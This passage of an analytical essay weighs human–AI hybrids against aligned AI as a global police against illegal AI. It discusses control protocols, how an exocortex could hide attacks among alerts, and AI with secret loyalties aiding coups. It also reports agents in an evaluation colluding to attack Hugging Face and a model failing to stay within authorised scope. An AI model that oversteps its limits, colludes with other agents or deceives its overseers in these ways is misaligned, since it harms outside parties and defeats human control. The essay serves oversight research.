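Even a level 1 police would have to trust some advanced AI on the hybrid path, because an exocortex is AI. The chemist's exocortex selects which results to show her, and if it leaves one out, she will probably never know. If it consists of narrow tools, her engineers can test each one much as they test other software. If it can plan and do research better than she can, somebody has to establish that it serves her, which is the alignment problem for a single user.

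She also has to sleep. If the exocortex keeps working through the night, it is a pure AI until she wakes up. If it shuts down, she loses a third of every day, which gives an advantage to any rival who ignores the rule. The police could require hardware that locks itself when the signal from her brain stops. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers tamper-proof hardware that blocks forbidden uses, and this lock would be a special case. But it would have to detect a living, attentive brain, and a thief could try to unlock it with a recording of her brain signal.

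Ten million strong hybrids would mean ten million exocortices in homes, offices and laboratories, each close to being a pure AI. A stolen aligned AI might refuse to help the thief, but an exocortex that was safe only because its owner supplied the goals would work for whoever connected it.

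## Whether the human part of a hybrid can keep up and stay in charge

An exocortex that gets its goals from its owner is safe only while she directs it. Yampolskiy has argued that no human could do this for long. Once the machine part is better at everything, the human part only slows the rest down and is eventually excluded. Somebody might disconnect the owner openly, or she might keep her implant and title while the machine makes all the decisions.

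The second outcome can happen without bad intentions. The chemist might start by approving every experiment, then approve only the expensive ones, and later just a monthly budget. Each change saves time, and nobody decides to remove her. A police force would face more of this pressure, because a slow decision could let an illegal AI escape.

### How one slow part limits the whole

If an unaided investigator needs 100 hours to trace a shipment of hidden chips, and five of those hours are judgements she must make herself, she will still need at least five hours as a hybrid. She can therefore be at most 20 times as fast, even if her machines do everything else instantly. If her part shrinks to one hour, the limit rises to 100 times. In general, when a share *s* of the work has to run at human speed, the whole can be at most 1/*s* times as fast, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

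Real machines take some time too. If they work 1,000 times as fast as the investigator, the hybrid's speed-up is 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/1,000).

| Human share of the work | Her part of a 100-hour job | Limit with instant machines | Speed-up with machines 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 hours | 10 times | 9.9 times |
| 5% | 5 hours | 20 times | 19.6 times |
| 1% | 1 hour | 100 times | 91 times |
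| 0.1% | 6 minutes | 1,000 times | 500 times |
| None (pure AI) | None | No limit | 1,000 times |

A pure AI running on the same machines would finish the job in six minutes. A hybrid that needs an hour of human judgement would take about 66 minutes, and even one that needs only six minutes of human judgement would take 12.

How much the human's slowness matters depends on the threat. A secret training run can last months, so an extra hour of human thought makes almost no difference. Once an illegal AI has started copying itself between data centres, an hour may be far too long. Hybrids would therefore be fast enough for preventive work, which ordinary inspectors can also do, but might be too slow for the emergencies that make people want superhuman police.

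More hybrids would help when there are many cases. A thousand investigators can trace a thousand shipments at once, but each shipment still takes an hour unless several people can divide the judgements.

Emulations mostly escape this limit because the human part itself can run faster. At 1,000 times normal speed, an emulated investigator would need 3.6 seconds for an hour's thought, so the bottleneck argument is much weaker against Turchin's upload than against a person with an implant. A pure AI might still judge better than an emulation because, as Sotala and Yampolskiy argued, brains are hard to modify. Implants already exist, but nobody can emulate a human brain yet.

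### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed measurements from most of a century and concluded that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They counted only differences that matter to the task, which for a typist include which key they press but not how hard they press it.

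A very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second. At that rate, six minutes of human judgement comes to 3,600 bits, equivalent to about 720 typed words.

Slow fingers don't seem to be the cause, because people are also slow at memorizing what they see. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, then covers his eyes and solves it. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so learning which one he faced took 65 bits, or about 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. By comparison, the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per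 second.

People also do their deliberate thinking one step at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a huge advantage. An officer with a thousand AI agents would have to consider their reports one by one.

The figure of 10 bits per second is rough and depends on what researchers count. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a comparison of human speech with animal communication, cites estimates of about 39 bits per second for speech when researchers count sounds and about 13 when they count words. Even the top of this range changes little for hybrids. At 50 bits per second, six minutes would amount to 3,600 words instead of 720.

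A more serious objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculated that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints, ten positions for each and ten readings a second. But Sauerbrei found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight", and choosing whom to arrest is a conscious task. An experienced detective's suspicions may come from a great deal of unconscious processing, but she still has to consider and act on them at the slower rate.

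Conscious thought might also be faster than anything people can express. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) treats this as an open question, because the existing estimates all come from people acting through ordinary bodies. The speedcuber's study phase is some evidence against faster hidden thought, since he was mostly looking and remembering. Jiang gives another reason to doubt it. Brains evolved to control bodies, so intentions far faster than the body would have had no use, and brain rhythms have stayed much the same in mammals whose brain sizes differ several thousandfold.

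### What brain implants can carry

Musk expects implants to overcome the limit. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), he predicted rates of 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a million within about five years. Zheng and Meister had named the belief behind such forecasts "the Musk illusion". In their account, people could think any of a thousand things in the next second, so they feel as if they could think them all at once. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

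So far, implants have restored abilities to people with paralysis without exceeding what healthy people can do. The most extensive record is in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026), which describes a man with ALS who was followed for nearly two years. The system detected his attempts to speak and turned them into text. He used it at home for more than 3,800 hours, held a full-time job and produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute. That is about 4.7 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method of counting. He could also move a cursor, at 2.9 bits per second in a formal test.

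A review, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, gives the record for communication through a brain implant as 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, compared with about 160 words a minute in ordinary conversation. Typing by imagined finger movements is slower. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6 per cent of words. According to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, the man who reached that speed started at about a third of it and improved with practice, while the decoder's design stayed the same.

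The highest figure for deliberate control comes from Neuralink, which says one participant passed 10 bits per second within a week, compared with 8 to 10 for healthy people using a mouse (reported in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience*, 2026). Rates from different tests are hard to compare, and *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured ordinary mouse use at only 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second. Even if Neuralink's figure is right, the best implant is roughly as fast as a mouse.

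Paradromics (2026) reports far higher rates, about 202 and 230 bits per second, in two sheep. These figures measure how much information the implant could read from brain cells that respond to sound. They show that the device has spare capacity, but the sheep were not choosing or communicating anything.

Jiang explains why the gap between the two kinds of rate may widen. A better implant can read words a person is considering, feelings she hasn't acknowledged and actions she is about to cancel, none of which is yet a decision. To communicate as herself, she has to select one, recognise it as hers and authorise it, and more electrodes don't necessarily speed that up. This matters a great deal for a police officer, because an implant might detect her flash of anger at a suspect within milliseconds, and it shouldn't treat that anger as an order.

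Software can reduce the number of choices a person has to make by predicting what she wants. This makes communication faster, but it also lets the machine make some of the choices. The man in Card and colleagues' study could correct his decoded sentences on the screen. Over the whole period he corrected about 13 per cent of them, and rated another 26 per cent as only "mostly correct". Accepting such sentences seems sensible in conversation, where a friend can usually guess the meaning, but it would be more worrying in a warrant.

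Somebody might instead widen the bottleneck by adding brain tissue. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) considers hybrids that include brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from cells. In its model, a person's capacity for authentic consent rises with the amount of biological tissue. The paper concludes that this capacity is unlimited because the amount of tissue is. That doesn't follow, because the capacity could keep rising as tissue is added and still never pass a fixed limit. The new tissue also wouldn't have developed alongside the person's values, so it is unclear why its approval would count as hers.

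### Does adding a person improve the decision?

A slow human part could still be worth having if it improved the decisions. Nobody has tested this with real hybrids, but many experiments have tested people who work at a screen with an AI adviser. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

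Combining people with AI tended to help where people alone had been better than the AI, and to make things worse where the AI alone had been better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content such as text. Police work consists largely of decisions, and hybrids are supposed to matter in a future where AI is better than people at most things.

A weaker partner can make a hybrid less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and a person overrides 30 per cent of its wrong answers and 5 per cent of its right ones. Even if she always replaces a wrong answer with a right one, she gains 3 percentage points and loses 4.5, so accuracy falls to 88.5 per cent. To improve accuracy, she has to override wrong answers at more than nine times the rate she overrides right ones. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, that rises to more than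 99 times.

Later studies used language models, with mixed results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors descriptions of patients and asked how they would treat each one. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with ordinary reference material, but took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it, and involving them made the process much slower.

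Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, asked 1,298 members of the public what might be wrong with an imaginary patient and what kind of care to seek. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, which was no better than people without them.

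This result is somewhat encouraging for defenders of hybrids. The trouble arose partly because users left out important details and misread the replies, and a closer connection between person and machine might reduce both problems. It would help less when a person communicates well but accepts a wrong answer.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied that failure in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and could consult an AI that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some questions and wrong on others. Compared with people working unaided, participants with access to the AI in the first experiment were 25 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. People who used the AI also became more confident, even when it had misled them. Rewards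 and feedback for correct answers did not remove the effect.

Training may not remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Half received correct AI advice on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The doctors knew which advice came from the AI but still followed much of it, and those given the errors scored about 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85 per cent for the others. The study was small, and doctors treating real patients might check more carefully.

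A hybrid might not know which answers come from its exocortex. The chemist's exocortex is supposed to deliver answers much as her memory would, which makes it fast. People can learn to distrust a screen, but distrusting something that feels like their own memory is probably harder. Engineers could mark every outside answer with a distinct sensation, but a person who stopped to check each one would lose much of the speed.

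### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

A recent incident illustrates how long people can take to respond when many AI systems act together. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

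In an independent investigation published on 26 August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. At ten seconds per item, one person would need about 24 eight-hour days to look through all the messages and files. Two dozen people could do it in a day, but each would see only a small part of the plan.

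Faster human thought would probably not have helped much. Deciding that agents in a test should stop attacking another company takes far less than a week, but OpenAI first had to discover that its agents were responsible. An implant gives its owner no advantage over a system she isn't watching. The public dates also don't show when anyone first noticed something wrong, so they are a poor measure of human reaction time.

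An automatic alarm could have taken effect much sooner, as could a rule that agents must get a person's permission before they touch an outside system, provided the agents had no way around it. A hybrid police could use both measures, but so could ordinary officials or an aligned AI. A hybrid would have relied on its exocortex to read 70,000 messages in time, and a pure AI police would have that too.

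### Setting goals and keeping a veto

The most natural reply to Yampolskiy is that the human core doesn't have to keep up, just as a head of state doesn't have to read every police report. Jiang's account of the body supports this reply better than Jiang may have intended. Somebody solving a Rubik's cube makes at most a few choices per second about which face to turn, while the spinal cord, the cerebellum and the sense of touch manage grip and balance. A few choices can therefore direct much fast, complicated activity. If the exocortex works like a larger body, 10 bits per second may be enough to steer it.

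The comparison fails because an exocortex that can run a worldwide investigation has to plan and interpret its orders, whereas the spinal cord has no plans for the cube. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) describes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it waits until it can stop safely. Under aligned control, it infers that she probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and may take her to the gym because it judges that exercise would do her good.

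An officer who orders her exocortex to stop an illegal AI faces the same range, from explicit control to an exocortex that understands her intent. Under explicit control, it might cut the power to a data centre that also serves a hospital, so she would have to foresee every such case at human speed. If it understands and does what she would want, she can give short orders and trust the results, but only because somebody has already aligned it with her.

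A veto requires less understanding from the machine, and the police could reduce the problem of delay by letting software freeze a suspicious system at once but requiring a person's approval for anything irreversible, such as destroying it. Human speed would then slow only the steps that can wait. But some freezes also do irreversible harm. Stopping a hospital's computers for an hour could kill patients, so engineers would have to decide in advance which freezes need a person's approval.

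The harder problem is deciding which alerts she sees. If the police receive 10,000 alerts a day and one officer can give proper attention to 100, her exocortex has to choose those 100. If it deliberately hides two real attacks among the other 9,900 alerts, and she checks ten of those alerts at random each day, her chance of finding an attack is about 0.2 per cent a day. If it hides two every day, her chance of finding at least one within 250 working days is about 40 per cent. More officers or a second, unrelated filter would improve these odds.

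She could also refuse to let the exocortex keep running. But a police force that protects the world from illegal AI can't easily do this, because switching the exocortex off leaves the world unprotected. The more the police depend on it, the more seriously it has to misbehave before shutting it down is worth the risk. A separate human-run police force could take over temporarily, if somebody had kept one ready.

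With all these arrangements in place, the human core would set policy, judge a small sample of cases and block some irreversible acts. These powers could prevent disasters, but an official with a keyboard can have all of them, and today's best implants would save her very little time. She might also judge better, since she can always tell which thoughts are her own. So anyone who wants a human core for its capability has to rely on emulations. An emulated officer could spend what felt like a day on each alert while less than 90 seconds passed outside.

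## Whether hybrids can be trusted with police power more than aligned AI

A person with implants may be no faster than an official with a keyboard, but a slow officer could still be better than a fast one if people can trust only the slow one. Defenders of hybrids can therefore give up the claim about speed and argue from hybrids' motives instead.

An officer with a human core already cares about most of what other people care about. She would die with everyone else in a catastrophe, and she seems to have nothing to gain by helping a pure AI escape. An AI officer might share goals with the AI it polices, especially if the same company trained both. This is probably the strongest part of the argument, since AI systems can cooperate to break rules, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

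How much an officer has at stake depends on what kind of hybrid she is. A person with implants needs food, air and a working society, while an upload needs only computers and electricity. Turchin counted it as an advantage that an upload would survive even if biological humans died out, because humanity would then continue in some form. But an upload that can survive their extinction has less of a selfish reason to prevent it.

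The claim that a human has no reason to side with pure AI is also too strong. People betray their employers for money, out of sympathy or because of their beliefs, and some might think that machines deserve to replace us. An officer might also help an illegal AI that could cure her dying child.

### Turchin's list of human failings

Turchin acknowledged that being human guarantees very little, noting that Hitler was human too. His list of traits that would make a bad Nanny includes abuse of power, the idea of revolt, changeable moods, cognitive biases and mental disorders. He also noted that most people would not want to be switched off after finishing a task. Alignment researchers worry about the same reluctance in AI, and a human core would have it from the start.

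The list also includes obsession. Turchin thought people can become fixated on almost anything and act like small paperclip maximisers, as hoarders do, though a lack of resources usually limits the damage. The head of a worldwide police force would have far more resources, so a fixation could do far more damage.

Turchin did not reply separately to this list. His closest answers are that people do not normally behave badly, that operators can test an upload, and that narrow AI can correct the upload's faults. The first is true, but most people have never had power over the whole world, so their ordinary behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do with it.

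The narrow AI that would regulate the upload's emotions creates a different problem. Suppose the upload angrily refuses an order to cut off a city's electricity in winter. To distinguish conscience from mutiny, the software would need a fairly good model of human values, and whoever built it would already have solved a good part of alignment. If the software can't make that distinction, it may calm the upload until the upload obeys, which would remove the conscience that was the reason for using a human.

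### Evidence that power corrupts

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues tested the abuse of power with real money in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. They recruited 478 business students and made 162 of them leaders, who decided what they and their followers would earn. A selfish choice gave the leader 50 extra points and cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, some had a more selfish option that gained them 150 points and cost their followers 180, and some had both. The estimated chance of a selfish choice was 39 per cent for leaders with the least power and 78 per cent for those with the most.

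In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked everyone what a responsible leader would do. Only about 3 per cent picked the selfish option. Then 168 leaders made 15 decisions each, and 72 of them received more power along the way. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47 per cent of those with little power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power.

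Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. Power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone, though testosterone would be a poor basis for selecting police. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* found no link between testosterone in young adults' hair and how much money they shared in a similar game. That study did not vary people's power, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier result.

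The experiments increased temptation together with power. The extra option paid three times as much as the ordinary selfish one. When a leader had three followers, they split a loss that a single follower would have borne alone, and some leaders may have thought it more acceptable to take a little from several people than a lot from one. Police power would probably come with similar temptations, but the results don't show that power changes a person's character.

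Another possibility is that power attracts dishonest people. Kim and Guinote (2021), in *Cheating at the Top*, reported five studies with 1,366 people and concluded that dominance, a lasting tendency to be forceful and assertive to get one's way, explains dishonesty more consistently than power does. People who scored higher on dominance reported luckier die rolls when those would win them prizes, and people with power at work tended to score higher.

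Two of these studies assigned power at random. In one, students who became managers in a simulated art gallery were slightly less inclined to excuse wrongdoing than their assistants. In the other, adults wrote about a time when they had power over somebody or when somebody had power over them, and then worked on a set of puzzles. There was no clear difference in how much the two groups cheated.

This doesn't show that power is harmless. In Kim and Guinote's survey of 179 workers, taking dominance into account reduced the estimated effect of power on cheating only from 0.36 to 0.30, although the effect was no longer statistically significant. Their tasks also gave powerful people no better opportunity to cheat than anyone else, whereas leaders in the other experiments could take money from their followers. A police officer who can search any computer and arrest its owner is more like those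 leaders.

Experiments that merely remind people of power have been hard to replicate. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, a replication atlas entry, records that a large project in 2016 failed to reproduce a well-known finding that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) reports mixed results, with an overall odds ratio of 0.85, where 1 means no effect, and a plausible range of 0.55 to 1.33.

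Lammers and colleagues defended the method. They found that the effect of remembered power on behaviour, including unethical behaviour, depended on how easily people could recall having power. If so, some of the failed replications may have used people who found this hard to recall. The failures weaken one explanation that Bendahan and colleagues gave for their results, that powerful people stop seeing how their decisions affect others, but not the results themselves, since the leaders in their study held real power.

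If dominant people seek power, the makers of a hybrid police should be wary of volunteers, but Turchin's plan is to advertise for somebody who would welcome immortality and some form of global power. Drawing names by lot from a list of qualified people would reduce this problem, but it would not remove the temptations of the job, which seem to affect honest people too.

Turchin's choice between a council and many copies of one person could matter a great deal. Suppose each candidate has a 10 per cent chance of becoming corrupt in office. Copies of one person would react in much the same way to the same temptations, so a force made up of them has roughly a 10 per cent chance of becoming mostly corrupt. In a council of nine people who fail independently, the chance that at least five become corrupt is about 0.09 per cent, though the real figure would be higher because corrupt members would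 try to recruit the others. Several unrelated AI models should likewise be safer than many copies of one model.

None of these experiments compared people with AI, so while they are a reason to trust human police less, they aren't enough reason to trust AI police more. An AI may lack the human psychology that Goertzel blamed for corruption. But a misaligned AI might still seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, and an AI that learned from human writing may have picked up some human habits.

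### Whether her values would survive the merger

A police officer who could resist corruption might still change after surgeons connect her brain to a machine. The closest evidence comes from deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver electrical pulses to the brain, often to treat the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, notes that some of these patients developed hypersexuality and that others reported more apathy. A device meant to improve movement can apparently also affect a person's desires and motivation.

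Such changes may be uncommon. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* describes them as usually mild and temporary, and often manageable by adjusting the stimulation. However, the evidence for this is limited. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, pointed to a lack of randomised trials. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* covers 77 publications, of which 65 were commentaries, literature reviews or similar texts, ten reported interviews, and only two contained original quantitative data.

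Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, argued that even the trials critics had called for might be unable to show whether stimulation directly changes personality. After surgery, a patient may take less medication, her disease may get worse, and she may behave differently simply because she can move freely again. Doctors could compare the same patient with the current on and off, but they would miss any change that develops slowly and persists after the current is switched off.

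Part of the disagreement is about what "personality" means. *Becoming more oneself?* discusses a definition so broad that it includes the brain's control of movement, so every successful treatment of a tremor would change the patient's personality. Some changes are also the purpose of the treatment. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that patients who are free of their compulsions may act more in line with their own desires, and it calls many of the ethical worries speculative.

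Whether psychologists consider an officer the same person after the operation hardly matters to a police force if she no longer cares whether a suspect is innocent. Inspectors would want to know whether she has kept particular habits, such as hesitating before doing something irreversible. They could give officers the same difficult cases before and after the operation, and also give those cases to a comparison group still waiting for it.

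The human in a hybrid might not notice that the machine has changed her. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* is based on interviews with researchers about devices that adjust their own stimulation. About 30 per cent of the researchers raised concerns about personality and identity, including the risk of mania. They were also concerned about patients who don't recognise that their state of mind is harming them. The human core of a hybrid is supposed to notice when something has gone wrong with the machine, but it can't do this reliably if the machine has altered the human's judgement.

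This evidence could mislead in either direction. The patients were ill and received the pulses as treatment. Implants that turn attempted speech into text, meanwhile, mainly read brain signals. But an exocortex that delivers answers as if they were memories would also have to write information into the brain, probably in many more places than today's electrodes reach.

A rare but serious effect would also be hard to detect in advance. If one officer in a hundred became dangerously indifferent after the operation, a trial with 100 volunteers would have a 37 per cent chance of including no such case. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one would require about 300 volunteers, all healthy people undergoing brain surgery.

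### Tampering with the implant

One researcher in those interviews feared that somebody could use brain stimulation to manipulate a patient's behaviour "either inadvertently or maliciously". An officer in the AI police would be an especially valuable target. An attacker who gained access to her implant might read secrets, feed her false information or influence her mood. The attacker wouldn't need complete control of her, since it might be enough to make her slightly more relaxed whenever a report came in from a particular laboratory.

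Insiders may be a greater danger than outsiders. The manufacturer, the maintenance staff and the government that employs her would all have legitimate access. Turchin's system for regulating an upload's emotions would give its operators this kind of control by design.

Engineers could build in limits on stimulation that no software update can change, and a switch that lets the officer disconnect herself. The police could require an independent engineer to approve any new settings, and an officer without an implant to approve any irreversible act. These measures would help, but the last relies on an ordinary human to check the hybrid.

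Attackers can tamper with an AI too, by changing its instructions or its internal parameters. But engineers can compare it with an approved copy and restore that copy if anything differs. Nobody can restore a biological brain from a copy, and if tampering changed an officer's opinions, her colleagues might think she had changed her mind on her own.

One advantage of a biological brain is that nobody can steal a copy of it. A thief with a copy of an AI or an emulation could try thousands of messages on it and keep the ones that deceive it best. Turchin acknowledged that specially designed inputs can fool people as well as neural networks, and gave optical illusions as an example. An attacker with a stolen emulation could look for inputs much more useful than optical illusions.

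### What testing can establish

An aligned AI is trustworthy by definition, so the comparison depends on how confident anyone could be that a particular AI is aligned. Developers can at least collect a lot of evidence. If they give identical copies of a model 3,000 staged opportunities to abuse power and none of the copies takes one, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the model would abuse power in fewer than one in a thousand situations like these.

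Nobody could test a person this way. She would remember the first few tests and watch for the next. She could also refuse, hire a lawyer or resign, and no decent employer would fake the kidnapping of her children to see what she would do. The evidence about her comes from her past instead. Unlike a new AI model, she has people who have known her for decades, and she did much of what they remember without expecting anyone to examine it later.

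Operators could test emulations about as thoroughly as AI, but only if the emulated people had weaker rights than other people. Turchin listed the enslavement of a simulated human among the objections to his plan. A volunteer could agree to the tests before she is scanned, but it is unclear why her consent should bind a copy that later begs the operators to stop. If AI systems turn out to have experiences that matter morally, the same objection would apply to testing them.

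The one-in-a-thousand figure also has a serious weakness, because it covers only situations that resemble the tests. Developers can't convincingly stage a situation in which a model controls the whole world, so the first convincing opportunity to seize power that it encounters might be a real one.

Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its operators had authorised. The tests found the problem before the public release. But staying within authorised limits is about the most basic requirement for a police force, and one of the leading developers could not yet get its newest model to meet it reliably.

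OpenAI also reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which means it is harder to detect misbehaviour by following what the model is doing and why. Monitoring an upload would probably have similar gaps because people do a lot of their thinking without words, even if, as Turchin thought, an upload could not hide its inner speech.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was more reassuring, rating the risk as "low". But a developer's rating applies to the uses and safeguards the developer has in mind. The same model would have far more opportunity to do harm if it could shut down any data centre on Earth, so a low rating in ordinary use would not qualify it for police power.

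Nobody could responsibly give police power to an existing AI, and no strong hybrid exists yet. But the methods for checking AI will probably improve faster than the methods for checking hybrids. Developers can shelve a model that fails a test, study it and train another, but a hybrid's employers can't do the same with her because she is a person.

### Seizure of power by whoever runs the police

Both an honest officer and an aligned AI might serve a government that wants to become a dictatorship. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could give its systems secret loyalties that security tests fail to detect and that take effect later. A few insiders could keep the most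 powerful AI for themselves and use it for planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design.

An AI police would combine many of these dangers. It would already have worldwide surveillance and the means to use force, and its job would be to stop anyone else from building an AI strong enough to resist it.

Coups have always needed many people, any of whom might refuse or talk. If each person who learns of a plot has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 100 people has only about a 0.6 per cent chance of staying secret, while one that needs five has a 77 per cent chance. If copies of a single upload staff the entire police force, the plotters have to win over only one mind. If the police are AIs that obey their owner, the owner may not have to win over anyone.

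A large hybrid police looks best on this question, because ten thousand officers with different upbringings and loyalties could refuse an order that an obedient AI would carry out. But this protection comes from the number of separate people involved, so officials without implants would provide it just as well. Implants might even weaken it, because faster officers could do the same work with fewer colleagues.

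On the direct path, solving alignment would remove one of the risks that a coup poses to the person planning it. A would-be dictator who relies on AI has to give it so much power that a misaligned one could take over for itself, but if he has solved alignment, he can be confident that it will hand the power back to him. So the direct path is safe from such coups only if somebody controls whose goals the police AI serves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Developers who can align an AI could also make it refuse to help anybody seize power, including themselves, though outsiders would have to check that they had done so.

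A hybrid police would need nearly all the same precautions, because every exocortex is an AI and could have a secret loyalty. If one company supplied the whole force, it could influence thousands of officers at once, and they might mistake its suggestions for their own ideas. The officers would also have ambitions that no developer could remove. These risks make the hybrid path more exposed to a coup than a direct path whose police AI comes from several suppliers and answers to more than one authority. But if a single leader owns the police AI and nobody else can inspect it, a large force of independent hybrids would be safer.

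## Whether enforcement by hybrids would be more legitimate

Hybrids might have more legitimacy as police, meaning the right to rule, and so be owed more respect, even if they are no faster than officials with keyboards and no easier to trust than aligned AI. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) illustrates legitimacy with the question of why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, may decide a defendant's bail conditions. Joe might be a better judge of character, but that gives him no right to lock anyone up.

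Legitimacy is different from both effectiveness and public acceptance. A vigilante who shut down every illegal data centre on Earth would be effective but would have no right to do it. People may also support a dictator who took power by fraud, or hate a court that has every right to rule against them.

### Three grounds for a right to rule

A right to rule might come from good results or from fair procedure. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that both are needed, because either alone leads to odd conclusions. If only results mattered, a court could legitimately treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. A court judged only on its procedure could reach a disastrous decision and still be beyond criticism, as long as it treated everyone with respect.

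Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, adds a third ground, a proper relation between rulers and ruled. He argues that only the community living under a power can give anyone the right to use it, through democratic procedures. His example is the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its content decisions. Lazar finds many of the Board's decisions reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but he thinks it has no authority to govern because its power comes from Facebook's decision to create it.

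Lazar accepts that a grave and urgent threat can sometimes justify unaccountable power. An AI police might well begin with that justification, after a narrow escape from disaster. But such emergencies should be rare, and a police force that has to last for decades can't treat the whole period as an emergency.

Good results do little to justify rule by hybrids. Danaher models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good results confer the right to rule, and one group is better than everybody else at producing them, that group should apparently rule. Someone who wants hybrids in charge because they are smarter than ordinary people would then have to support replacing them with an aligned AI as soon as it was smarter than the hybrids. Defenders of hybrids therefore need to base their case on procedure and on the relation between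 rulers and ruled.

### The case for hybrids

Suppose the AI police freeze a university laboratory's computers and ruin a year of malaria research. The professor in charge wants to know who did this and why. If the police are hybrids, the professor can find the officer responsible and ask. A court can try that officer, and the government can dismiss them.

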